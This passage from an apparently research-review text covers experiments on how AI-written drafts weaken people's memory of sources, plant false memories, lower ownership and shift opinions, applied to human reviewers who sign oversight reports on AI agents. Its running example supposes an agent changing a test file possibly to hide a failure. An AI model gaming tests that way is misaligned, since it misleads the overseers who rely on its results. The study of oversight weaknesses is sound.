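Zindulka and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model as the other contributor. They recruited 184 adults online, three quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and gave five ideas for each in one to three keywords. They then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, 40 in all. A chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so that participants had help with the idea only, the sentence only, both, or neither.

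About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they remembered working on each. If they did, they said separately whether they had come up with the idea and the sentence alone or with AI support, and rated their confidence in both answers. They did not see the keywords again. Only 18 people guessed at the start of this session that it would be about their memory of the earlier ideas.

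The table shows the estimates from the statistical model that Zindulka and colleagues fitted to the answers.

| Idea | Sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about the source of the idea | Right about the source of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | about 98.3% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

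Zindulka and colleagues report that people remembered their unaided work 97.6% of the time, which looks like a misprint because 97.6% is also the lower end of the margin of error they give. They also report that the odds of remembering were 3.29 times as high for unaided work as for people's own ideas in the AI's sentences, which people remembered 94.7% of the time. That rate corresponds to odds of about 17.9, and multiplying by 3.29 gives odds of about 59, or 98.3%. The comparison with work where the AI supplied both the ideas and the sentences gives the same figure.

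Participants rarely forgot that they had worked on something, though they forgot more often when the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence. When shown new sentences on topics they had worked on, they also claimed to remember about 39% of them, even though each contained a distinctive name such as "AquaClean". A reviewer might similarly believe they had checked a part of a log that they never opened, because it concerns a case they know.

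People were much worse at remembering the source of an idea when they had written up an AI's idea than when they had done everything themselves. They answered correctly 37.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% without AI, a relative drop of about 59%. Zindulka and colleagues report a 95% drop because they compare the odds of a correct answer, which fell from about 12.2 (92.4 ÷ 7.6) to about 0.61 (37.7 ÷ 62.3).

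That is still a very poor result. The question had only two answers, so people guessing at random would have said that about half of the AI's ideas were their own. These participants said so of about 62%.

These errors came mainly from mixing the participant's work with the AI's, since participants did far better when the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence. If help with each part had reduced accuracy independently, the two odds ratios would multiply, giving odds of 12.2 × 0.05 × 0.14, or about 0.09. Participants would then have been right only about 8% of the time when the AI supplied both parts, but they were right 79.3% of the time.

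### Why writing up an AI's idea gave the worst result

The older experiments predict this result. To write a sentence about an AI's idea, people have to think about how it would work and find words for it. A week later they remember that effort, which is usually a good sign that an idea was their own.

Participants could see the sentence but not the original keywords when they answered, so they may have simply assumed that the idea and the sentence came from the same source. More than half said that writing style had helped them tell their own contributions from the AI's. This simpler explanation could also account for much of the pattern. Assuming a single source gives correct answers when the idea and sentence share a source and wrong answers when they don't, which fits all four results, including the accuracy of only 64.0% for participants' own ideas when the AI had written the sentences.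 The idea-improvement effect does not explain that low accuracy, because in that case participants had not developed anyone else's idea.

People mistook more of the AI's ideas for their own than they mistook their own for the AI's. This difference cannot be explained just by people assuming that an idea and its sentence came from the same source. Remembered effort could explain it, as could a general tendency to claim ideas when unsure. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people develop an AI's idea and later showing them the idea without the sentence.

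Whichever explanation is right, reviewers who credit their own conclusion to the AI may waste an hour rechecking it, but if they mistake the AI's conclusion for their own, they may never recheck it.

The results also complicate the advice to edit AI drafts heavily. A reviewer who leaves the repair explanation as the AI wrote it is like the participants who took both parts from the AI and usually knew they had. If the reviewer rewrites it in their own words, they should remember the content more easily, but they may be more likely to think they worked it out from the log. A record of who typed each sentence would not correct that mistake, because it would show the reviewer as the writer.

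However, when participants used the AI, they could paste its text and delete parts of it but could not type changes. The experiment therefore did not cover a reviewer who rewrites half of an AI's sentence, a case that falls somewhere between the four combinations.

The percentages may understate how well participants remembered sources, because someone could have typed their own idea into the chatbot and pasted back its version. The researchers would have counted that idea as the AI's, so some apparent mistakes about ideas may have been fair answers. The percentages may also overstate how well participants remembered, because they answered the source questions only for items they recognised. They failed to recognise about 12% of the items where the AI supplied both the idea and the sentence, so the source results for those items come from the better-remembered ones.

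No participant in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment had a human partner, so it cannot show whether chatbots cause more confusion than people do. Students in Perfect and Stark's groups confused each other's ideas with their own without any AI. The two studies' rates are not comparable, because Perfect and Stark reported shares of the ideas people recalled, whereas Zindulka and colleagues asked about each idea in turn.

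The most important limitation for oversight is that participants did not have to find errors. The ideas were suggestions for public problems, in sentences typically 26 words long, and participants had no evidence to check them against. The experiment supports the claim that AI drafting weakens source memory, but it does not test whether weaker source memory leads to missed errors.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

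A reviewer who is unsure where an explanation came from can go back and check. This works only if people feel less sure when they are wrong, but they felt no less sure when they misremembered the source of ideas from work done partly with AI.

Participants' average confidence about the source of an idea, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 85.2 when they had done everything themselves and 80.0 when they had written up an AI's idea. Accuracy fell much more, by about 55 points. With no AI involved, people were 10.6 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. This difference was 5.0 points when the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentences. For both kinds of mixed work, where the AI had supplied only one of the two, it was under 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people had put AI ideas into their own sentences, higher confidence went with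 slightly lower accuracy (a weak correlation of −0.09).

Confidence was a somewhat better guide to accuracy for the sentences. In all four combinations, participants were more confident when they were right, but the correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.28. At the end, they overestimated their overall scores by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

An auditor would therefore learn little by asking a reviewer who had rewritten an AI's explanation, "Are you sure that was your own conclusion?" They would learn more by asking which log entries led the reviewer to it, because that tests the reviewer's reasons directly.

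### Separating memory from guessing

Some correct answers in a two-choice test are guesses. To separate guesses from memory, Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model that treats each answer as a series of steps. In the model, a person either recognises an item or doesn't. If they do, they either remember its source or guess, and the guess may favour one answer.

Participants recognised 86% of their items, according to the model's estimates. They remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they had to guess, they guessed "AI" for 43% of ideas and 60% of sentences, so they leaned slightly towards claiming ideas as their own and towards crediting the AI with sentences.

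These estimates show how a respectable score can hide poor memory. For an AI's idea that a person recognises, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of remembering the source plus the chance of guessing correctly without remembering:

0.39 + (0.61 × 0.43) ≈ 0.65

The person would be right about 65% of the time while remembering the source only 39% of the time.

Zindulka and colleagues regard the model as confirming their other results, but it gives weaker support for the effect of AI. It uses one set of probabilities for all four combinations, so it cannot show that memory was worse in some of them. It also cannot reproduce the worst result. Someone with no source memory who guessed "AI" 43% of the time would be right about 43% of the AI's ideas, yet participants were right about only 37.7% of the AI's ideas that they had written up themselves. They must have been more inclined to claim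 an idea after writing the sentence, either as a guess or because they falsely remembered thinking of it.

The model's estimate of memory for sentences may also include recognition of writing style. Zindulka and colleagues think participants relied mostly on memory, because people in other studies identify AI-written text only 50% to 55% of the time, far below the accuracy in this study. But people in those other studies had to tell an AI's writing from a stranger's. Recognising one's own writing is probably easier, and some of Zindulka and colleagues' participants mentioned clues such as British or American English.

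### When an AI's summary is wrong

The tests so far concern who supplied an idea, regardless of whether it was true. An AI draft can also contradict what the reviewer saw in the log. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a wrong AI summary changes what people remember about an event they watched.

The experiment updates a classic 1978 study in which Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction and then gave some of them false information about the road sign. Those people did worse on later recognition tests. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. According to the source monitoring framework, it can arise when people mistake something they read afterwards for something they saw.

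SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes how Sim and colleagues adapted the test. Participants watched a short animation in which a red car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign, turned and hit a pedestrian. They returned 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and answered 12 questions about the video, each with two possible answers. Of the 331 people who completed both sessions, 328 passed the attention checks. Those who had read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time. Those whose summary named the wrong sign were correct 44.8% of the time and otherwise chose the sign they had read about. Participants had not forgotten the video in general, since they were right 96.6% of the time about whether it took place in the day or at night.

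The 39-percentage-point difference combines the help from an accurate summary with the harm from a misleading one. Someone who had barely noticed the sign could take the answer from either summary and be right or wrong accordingly. The summary would then fill a gap in memory rather than replace a memory. A reviewer who has skimmed part of a log has many such gaps, which the draft would fill. If gap-filling explains most of the effect, reading the log more closely should offer some protection.

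Participants adopted the false detail at similar rates whether they were told that the summary came from an AI or a person, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either. Source confusion could explain these results, since knowing that an AI wrote the summary does not help someone remember whether a detail came from the summary or the video.

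Timing may have made the effect larger. In the 1978 experiments, false information did more harm when people received it just before the test than straight after the event, and participants in the new study read the summary in the same session as the test. A reviewer reads the AI's draft soon after the log, which should be less harmful. But when the colleague asks a question a month later, the reviewer would naturally reread the report before answering, and any false detail in it would then be fresh in memory.

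### Planted errors and the errors AI makes by itself

Sim and colleagues planted the wrong sign in the summaries, so the memory experiment shows the effect of such an error but not its frequency. To find out how often AI summaries go wrong, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise two versions of the video five times. SmarterArticles reports that all 20 summaries contained mistakes, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. These rates come from only two short animations, one prompt and two models, so they are a poor guide to how well other systems summarise other material, including agent logs.

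The two halves of the study concern different errors. The models' most striking failure was leaving out the collision, whereas the memory experiment replaced one sign with another. People who watched a collision might well remember it even if the summary left it out, and might notice the omission, but the experiment did not test this. The draft in the running example made another kind of error when it described a real change to a test file as a repair, which misinterprets the event rather than adding a false detail. The study did not test whether an AI's interpretation can change what a reviewer remembers seeing.

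Other experiments have found similar effects with chatbots. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), an AI interviewed people who had watched a crime and asked misleading questions, for example about a gun when the attacker had a knife. The questions increased false memories. People were more susceptible if they knew more about AI technology or were less familiar with chatbots, whereas Sim and colleagues found no effect of familiarity. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment closer to drafting. After reading an article, participants either read an AI's summary of it or discussed it with an AI. Some summaries and some discussions included false points. Participants then said which points had appeared in the article. Misleading conversations could increase false memories, and reviewers who draft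 with a chatbot often discuss the case with it first.

Images can have the same effect. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) found that people had more false memories after seeing AI-altered versions of pictures. The increase was largest when the AI had changed the surroundings, with 2.2 times as many false memories as without alterations.

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people recalled more facts about historical events after reading AI-generated summaries than after reading human-written ones. A summary therefore does not damage memory just because an AI wrote it, and a clear and accurate draft could likewise help a reviewer remember a case. But the people in the study had not witnessed the events, so they had no memories of their own for the text to contradict.

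The participants in the sign experiment could not rewatch the video before answering, but a reviewer can usually reopen the log. Rereading it should prevent many such errors, if the reviewer sees a reason to look. However, a reviewer whose memory of the log already matches the draft will not notice a conflict that would prompt them to check.

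## Writing experiments with language models: recall, ownership and opinion

Participants in the chatbot source test wrote single sentences. A reviewer's report is longer and has to sustain an argument, so experiments in which people write whole essays or letters resemble it more closely. The best known of these tested whether writers could quote their own essays.

### Quoting an essay minutes after writing it

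Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided 54 people from five universities around Boston into three groups of 18. In each session, everyone had 20 minutes to write an essay on a prompt from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, such as "Is having too many choices a problem?" One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use any website but no language model, and the third had no tools. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions and wore a headset that recorded their brain activity.

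Right after each essay, an interviewer asked participants to quote any sentence from it without looking and to say how much of the essay was theirs. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group quoted a sentence correctly and how many claimed full ownership.

| Session | Correct quotation: ChatGPT | Correct quotation: web search | Correct quotation: no tools | Full ownership: ChatGPT | Full ownership: web search | Full ownership: no tools |
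|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

Nobody in the ChatGPT group could quote their first essay correctly, and the gap between them and the no-tools group was far too large to be chance. In the second session, most of the ChatGPT group could quote correctly. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still occur about 66% of the time in session 2 and 23% in session 3.

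People probably recovered because they now knew the question was coming, as Kosmyna and colleagues had expected. One ChatGPT user remarked after the second session that "long sentences make it hard to memorize", so at least some participants may have been preparing an answer. The same pattern was milder in the word-list experiments, where readers closed part of the gap when they expected a test. Reviewers don't usually expect a test, so the first session is the better guide to their situation. But the later sessions show that people can remember sentences from an essay they wrote with ChatGPT if they have a reason to.

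Exact wording is also the least important part of a report for a reviewer to remember. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning, and think understanding the meaning would be more relevant. They add that ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to repeat. The interviewers did ask people to summarise their main arguments, which is close to what a colleague would ask a reviewer, but Kosmyna and colleagues report no results for that question.

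People in the ChatGPT group also worked in very different ways. Some asked for a whole essay, while six said after the first session that they valued ChatGPT mainly for help with language. One of these six said that ChatGPT had checked the grammar and "everything else came from the brain". Since nobody in the group quoted correctly in that session, even people who say they composed most of their essay must have failed. This is odd, because 16 of the 18 people without tools succeeded. Perhaps light help with wording disrupts memory for sentences more than expected, or perhaps the scoring was strict about small changes. Stanković and colleagues want more detail on how the researchers matched quotations to essays. Without results for each way of working, the experiment can't show whether a reviewer who outlines first remembers more than one who edits a finished draft.

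### When the groups switched tools

Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session. The nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and the other nine, who had written without tools, used it. Everyone chose from topics they had already written about. This switch could have shown whether using AI weakens people's memory of what they later write by themselves, but the paper contains two contradictory accounts of what happened.

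In their results section, Kosmyna and colleagues report that only one of the nine people now using ChatGPT quoted their new essay correctly, compared with seven of the nine who had just given ChatGPT up and were writing alone. In their discussion section, they attribute the failures to the group that had given ChatGPT up, a contradiction that Stanković and colleagues point out.

Kosmyna and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether three earlier sessions with ChatGPT harmed recall. In the results section, recall depended on the tool people had just used, and the earlier sessions did no visible harm. According to the discussion, however, those sessions left people unable to quote an essay they had written without help. The results section's account seems likelier because it is reported for two separate interview questions and ownership followed the same pattern. Eight of the nine people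 now writing alone claimed full ownership, compared with five of the nine using ChatGPT. But the abstract agrees with the discussion, so Kosmyna and colleagues would have to settle the matter from their recordings.

A less famous result is more relevant to a reviewer who is questioned about a case a month later. Only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three prompts they had written about in earlier sessions, whereas all nine of the people who had written without tools did. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. People in the source test by Zindulka and colleagues rarely forgot that they had worked on something, but they were shown their own sentences after a week, whereas the essay writers had to recognise the topic from the prompt. Some ChatGPT users had asked it to summarise the prompts to help them choose one, so they may never have read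 the originals closely. A reviewer who has a model summarise the log could forget a case for the same reason.

The essays that former ChatGPT users wrote alone also contained phrases from their earlier ChatGPT sessions. The AI's wording may have stuck with them even though they couldn't quote it, or they may have repeated themselves, as people tend to do when they return to a topic. The experiment can't show which, because it had no group that wrote about a familiar topic with the same tool as before.

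### The brain recordings and the idea of cognitive debt

Kosmyna and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" for when relying on a language model saves a person mental effort now but weakens their critical thinking later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to taking on a debt. Other researchers use "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding of a system, which is a different problem from one person's loss of ability.

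The main evidence for debt in the essay experiment is brain connectivity, a statistical estimate of how strongly the signal at one electrode influences the signal at another. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group. When its members wrote without tools in the fourth session, their connectivity was still lower than that of the no-tools group in its later sessions.

That comparison is unfair because the no-tools group had more practice. The former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the experiment, while the no-tools group had already done so three times, and its connectivity had risen after the first session. The former ChatGPT users scored higher on their first attempt than the no-tools group had on its first, although they had the advantage of a familiar topic. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding people who keep the same tool on a familiar prompt, which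 would separate the effect of practice from that of switching.

The meaning of low connectivity is also unclear. Kosmyna and colleagues counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, and Stanković and colleagues explain that a group with fewer of these does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Differences in attention, strategy or motivation could produce the same result. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. Kosmyna and colleagues describe the ChatGPT group's lower connectivity in the third session as consistent with people becoming more efficient at a familiar task.

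Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also note that the researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes without explaining clearly how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. These problems are serious for the brain results and for anything in the fourth session, but they matter little for the first quotation test, where the difference was 0 against 16 out of 18.

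The recall results do not look like the effect of an accumulating debt. People got better at quoting after the first session, whereas a growing debt should have made them worse. People who used web search also quoted about as well as people with no tools, which does not fit the idea that recall worsens steadily as outside help increases.

Kosmyna and colleagues have argued against the more dramatic readings of their study. On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they call the study preliminary and urge caution about its conclusions. The paper refers to a "likely decrease in learning skills", but on the website they call for further work on "any potential changes". In an FAQ quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), they ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" or "harm". No revised paper or direct replication was known by late 2026. Until one appears, the study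 is good evidence that people who write with ChatGPT and don't expect to be questioned remember little of the exact wording, but it is poor evidence of lasting damage.

### Does the text feel like one's own?

The ownership answers in the essay experiment are harder to interpret than the quotations. In the first session, three ChatGPT users said that none of the essay was theirs, and nobody in the other groups did. But fewer people claimed full ownership after using web search than after using ChatGPT, and the paper lists answers for only 13 of the 18 web search users and 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users. Stanković and colleagues raise a more basic problem: a person who says "half of it was mine" may be correctly reporting how much they wrote, in which case low ownership would be a sign of good source memory.

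Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured the feeling of ownership more carefully. They had 176 people recruited online each write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach. Writers had to request each suggestion, which was at most a sentence long, and could accept or ignore it. On a 7-point scale, they rated their ownership about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. They also reported about 0.9 points less effort, and the quality of the texts was broadly similar.

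This help was mild compared with a complete AI draft, so a drop of this size is notable. However, the text written without AI was always the email. People may feel more ownership of an email than of a business proposal, whoever helps with it, and the design cannot separate that from the effect of AI. Having some people write the proposal alone would separate the two.

Half of the participants got suggestions matched to a sample of their own writing. They felt more ownership of their text than the other half did, by about 0.43 points, even though about five percentage points more of it came from the AI. A tool that imitates a reviewer's style might therefore make a report feel like the reviewer's own work without the reviewer having thought any harder about the log.

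### Acting on goals that an AI wrote

Most experiments on ownership end once the writing is finished. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) also checked what people did afterwards. They asked 470 people to reflect on the past year in writing. Half then wrote three personal goals, and the other half received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals scored much higher on the usual criteria, such as being specific and measurable (*d* = 2.26), but people felt far less ownership of them (*d* = 1.38). With an ownership difference that large, a randomly chosen person who wrote their own goals would report more ownership than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 84% of the time.

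Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. Lower ownership statistically accounted for all of the drop in motivation but only part of the drop in action.

Chi and colleagues randomized who wrote the goals, so the difference in action is strong evidence that writing one's own goals matters. The role of ownership is less certain because they did not randomize how much ownership people felt. People who write a goal also spend time working out what it would involve, which could lead to both a feeling of ownership and action.

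For a reviewer, these results matter most for the parts of a report that call for follow-up. Suppose the AI's draft recommends checking the agent's next three runs for changes to test files. If the results carry over, the reviewer would be less likely to make those checks than if they had thought of the recommendation and written it themselves. But personal goals are an extreme case, because they concern who someone wants to become and nobody else enforces them, whereas a workplace can schedule a follow-up check and assign it to a named person.

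### Signing text that does not feel like one's own

In 2024, Draxler and colleagues called a related finding the AI ghostwriter effect. As Chi and colleagues summarise it, people often did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, yet did not publicly declare that AI had written it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. In 2025, Joshi and Vogel also found that writing with AI lowers people's sense of ownership, and that longer prompts can partly restore it. Zhang and Chi's experiments extend this work to sentence-level suggestions and later action.

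The ghostwriter effect means that a signature is little evidence of whether the signer considers the text their own. This was true before AI, since officials have long signed letters that their staff drafted. But a colleague who reads a signed oversight report will probably assume that the reviewer did the reasoning, and the reviewer may not think to correct that.

The ownership people feel when they write can also differ from what they later remember as their own. Participants in the source test often claimed the AI's ideas as their own a week after writing them up. Someone who feels on the day that a report is mostly the AI's work might still remember its main explanation as theirs a month later. These studies measured either the feeling or the memory, but an experiment could check this by asking the same people about both.

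### Writing assistants that shift the writer's opinion

AI drafting might also change the judgment itself. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from a language model set up to favour one side. The suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In the survey, people who had written alone were about evenly divided, while 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society.

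People who wrote with the assistant still began more positively and ended more critically, as people writing alone did. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that the assistant added to the writer's own line of thought and did not replace it. That may be part of why such influence is hard to notice, since the post still reads like something the writer would say.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. An AI assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions, and writers' opinions moved towards its position. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Williams-Ceci notes in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that autocomplete suggestions are now common in email and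 document editors.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also had some people read the same suggestions as ordinary text. Reading them had a weaker effect than writing with them. Part of the influence must therefore come from the writing, and the researchers think this happens because people work the biased viewpoints into their own sentences. This fits the experiments on improving ideas, in which people came to treat an idea as theirs after working on it. It also complicates the hope that active involvement protects a reviewer, because the people who wrote with the AI's suggestions in this experiment were more involved than those who only read them, and were more influenced.

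Questions about social media or other public issues have no correct answer that participants could look up. A reviewer has a log, and may have reached a firm verdict before opening the draft, so they should be harder to sway. The danger is greatest where the log is ambiguous. Whether a change to a test file was a repair or an attempt to hide a failure can depend on how the reviewer weighs several small clues, and a draft that consistently describes the agent's actions charitably could change the verdict. The studies also measured opinions soon after writing, so it is unclear how much of the shift would remain a month later. Movement towards the AI's view is harmful only when that view is wrong, and an accurate draft could correct a reviewer who had misread the log.

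### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several kinds in three experiments on medical decisions, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. People were less likely to follow the AI's incorrect suggestions or pick up its biases when they were told how often it was wrong rather than how often it was right. The two statements contain the same information, so the difference came from the wording. A chatbot is also less persuasive when people see it as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

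One explanation for the difference is that a medical recommendation or a chatbot's argument stays separate from the person's own view, so someone who has just been warned can look at it and reject it. Autocomplete adds biased material a few words at a time to a sentence the writer is already composing, which leaves less of a distinct claim to reject. The experiments can't confirm this because they also used different tasks, warnings and measures of influence.

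Reviewing an AI draft of a whole report falls between checking an AI's claims and writing with its suggestions. The reviewer can check complete claims one at a time, as in the medical experiments. But most reviewers then edit the draft, which means writing with the AI's suggestions. If the explanation is right, a warning would work best before the editing starts, while the reviewer can still treat each claim as the AI's.

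### Defending a judgment one never made

People can defend a choice they did not make. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in some rounds used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants missed most of the switches. Many explained why they preferred the face in their hand, and some mentioned features that the face they had chosen did not have. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

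In 2012, Hall, Johansson and a colleague ran an experiment that more closely resembled signing a report. People marked on a paper form how much they agreed with moral statements, and a trick page then reversed the meaning of some statements. When the experimenters asked them to explain their answers, many participants argued for the opposite of the view they had originally marked.

Suppose the reviewer in the running example had privately concluded, with real doubt, that the change to the test file was probably a repair, but the AI's draft called it a repair without qualification. Choice blindness suggests that the reviewer might sign the draft without noticing the difference and later defend the stronger claim in good faith, sounding sincere to a colleague.

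The comparison is limited because people in these experiments had no reason to suspect a trick, and judging faces takes seconds and has no consequences. A reviewer knows that a model wrote the draft, has the text in front of them and is supposed to check it. Many reviewers also won't have formed a verdict before reading the draft. In that case there is no earlier choice for the draft to contradict, and the problem is closer to automation bias.

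The closest evidence from AI writing suggests that people may also accept distortions they know about. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about political issues with and without AI. Another 11,091 people judged the writers from their paragraphs, without knowing which ones involved AI. With AI, writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after the researchers told them about the distortions.

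This differs from choice blindness because these writers knew what the AI had done and kept the text anyway, perhaps because it was better written, while the people holding the wrong photograph did not know about the switch. For a reviewer, the likely harm is that an oversight report leaves out their doubts. If the report sounds more certain than the reviewer was, nobody can later tell from it how confident they were, and the reviewer may come to rely on it as a record of what they thought.

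An experiment on signing AI drafts would be easy to design. Reviewers would read a log and record a verdict and their confidence in it. They would then receive an AI draft that states the verdict more strongly or reverses it, and the researchers would count how many reviewers corrected the draft before signing. A month later, the reviewers would explain their verdict without seeing their original notes.

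### The missing test of error catching

None of these writing experiments tested whether people could later find a mistake in what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues warn that cognitive debt leads to less critical inquiry and greater vulnerability to manipulation, but their participants wrote opinion essays and never had to detect a false claim. Someone who cannot quote a sentence may still spot an error in it when rereading it.

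The opinion experiments come closest to testing whether reviewers catch errors. A reviewer whose opinion of an agent has moved towards the one in the draft will probably look less hard for evidence against it, both when signing and when a colleague raises a doubt. But the participants only answered survey questions. To test error catching, researchers would have to plant errors in AI drafts, give those drafts to some people while others write their own reports, and later show everyone new evidence that contradicts one of the conclusions. They would need to record false alarms as well as catches. They would also need to plant comparable errors in the material the unaided writers work from, because people make their own mistakes when they write reports, and those may be easier or harder for them to see.

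## Proofreading and reasoning experiments: are one's own errors harder to see?

The last step in the suspected chain from AI drafting to missed errors rests on the assumption that people find mistakes more easily in a text they remember well and feel is theirs. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption since the 1980s with proofreading tasks. Proofreading is far simpler than reviewing an agent's log, but the researchers plant the errors themselves, so they know how many each person missed.

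### Familiar text is easier to proofread

Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, tested whether knowing a passage helps people see errors in it. Some participants read a correct version several times and then proofread a version with misspellings, such as *ahout* for *about*. Others saw only the version with errors. Burgoyne (2019), reviewing this research in the doctoral dissertation *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, reports that the people who knew the passage caught about 10% more of the misspellings and worked faster.

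In a second paper, *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy and Begin (1984) concluded that people who already understand a passage have more attention left for its words. They found that these readers' speed was not explained by scanning for odd strings of letters instead of reading, as had been suspected. In 1986 Levy and other collaborators planted errors that were real words, such as *sale* in place of *sail*. Familiarity helped with these too, although finding them requires following the meaning. People who know what a passage originally meant can compare each sentence with that memory.

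How people become familiar with a text seems to affect whether familiarity helps them proofread it. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes the evidence as contradictory, although authors should be the best proofreaders if familiarity always helps. In one study it reviews, people became less likely to spot errors the better they knew the text, perhaps because they had studied whole essays but proofread only isolated sentences. In other research, people noticed more misspellings in a passage if they had typed it out beforehand, but not if they had used its information to write their own essay. This doesn't fit well with the idea that remembering a text better helps people find its errors, because composing an essay should improve memory more than copying does, yet only copying helped.

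### Proofreading an essay one has just written

Daneman and Stainton (1993) directly compared writers with other readers as proofreaders. Participants spent 30 minutes writing about student life and then proofread an essay to which the researchers had added errors, such as *student like* for *student life*. Some participants got their own essay back. Others got someone else's essay after reading a correct copy of it three times, and the rest got an essay they had never seen.

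Burgoyne recounts that people who proofread their own essays caught 20% fewer errors than people who proofread a familiar essay by someone else. That second group caught 7% more than people who proofread an unfamiliar essay. If these are percentage points, as in Burgoyne's own results, people proofreading their own essays did about 13 points worse than people who had never seen the text.

Daneman and Stainton's explanation is that writers read what they expect to see in their own work. They look closely at only a word here and there and fill in the rest from memory of what they meant to write. Someone who has read another person's essay three times knows roughly what it means but still has to look at the words.

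In a second experiment, people proofread their own essays two weeks after writing them and did as well as people proofreading a familiar essay by someone else. Daneman and Stainton concluded that the writers' earlier difficulty had come from extreme familiarity with the text, not from having written it. On this account, a reviewer who edits an AI draft should be better at spotting errors on the day of signing than one who wrote their own report, because they know the text but did not compose it. The advantage would be gone by the time a colleague asks about the case a month later, since the reviewer who wrote their own report would also have enough distance from it by then.

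### Failures to find the effect again

Later results have mostly gone against Daneman and Stainton's first experiment. Pilotti and Chodorow (2009) used a computer program to replace small grammatical words with other real words, which a spell-checker would usually accept. Participants proofread their own passage and someone else's, and the errors were easier to notice in their own. The results also suggested that changing how a text looks, which makes it feel less familiar, could make errors harder to notice, although people who change the font before a final read expect the opposite.

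Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012), in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, had 36 people search for a particular letter in their own essay and in a stranger's, and they missed it less often in their own. The task tested whether people notice letters rather than errors, but if they were filling in familiar words from memory, they should have missed more letters in their own essays.

Burgoyne ran two eye-tracking experiments, which also appeared in a 2022 journal article. The first largely repeated Daneman and Stainton's experiment, and students who proofread their own essays caught slightly more errors than students who proofread someone else's. Perhaps they did not know their essays well enough to be overfamiliar with them. In the second experiment, Burgoyne therefore had half of the 100 students study the essay before proofreading it, which made four groups of 25.

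| Essay | All errors caught | Wrong words caught | Misspellings caught | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, not studied | 85.4% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 181 |
| Own, studied | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 163 |
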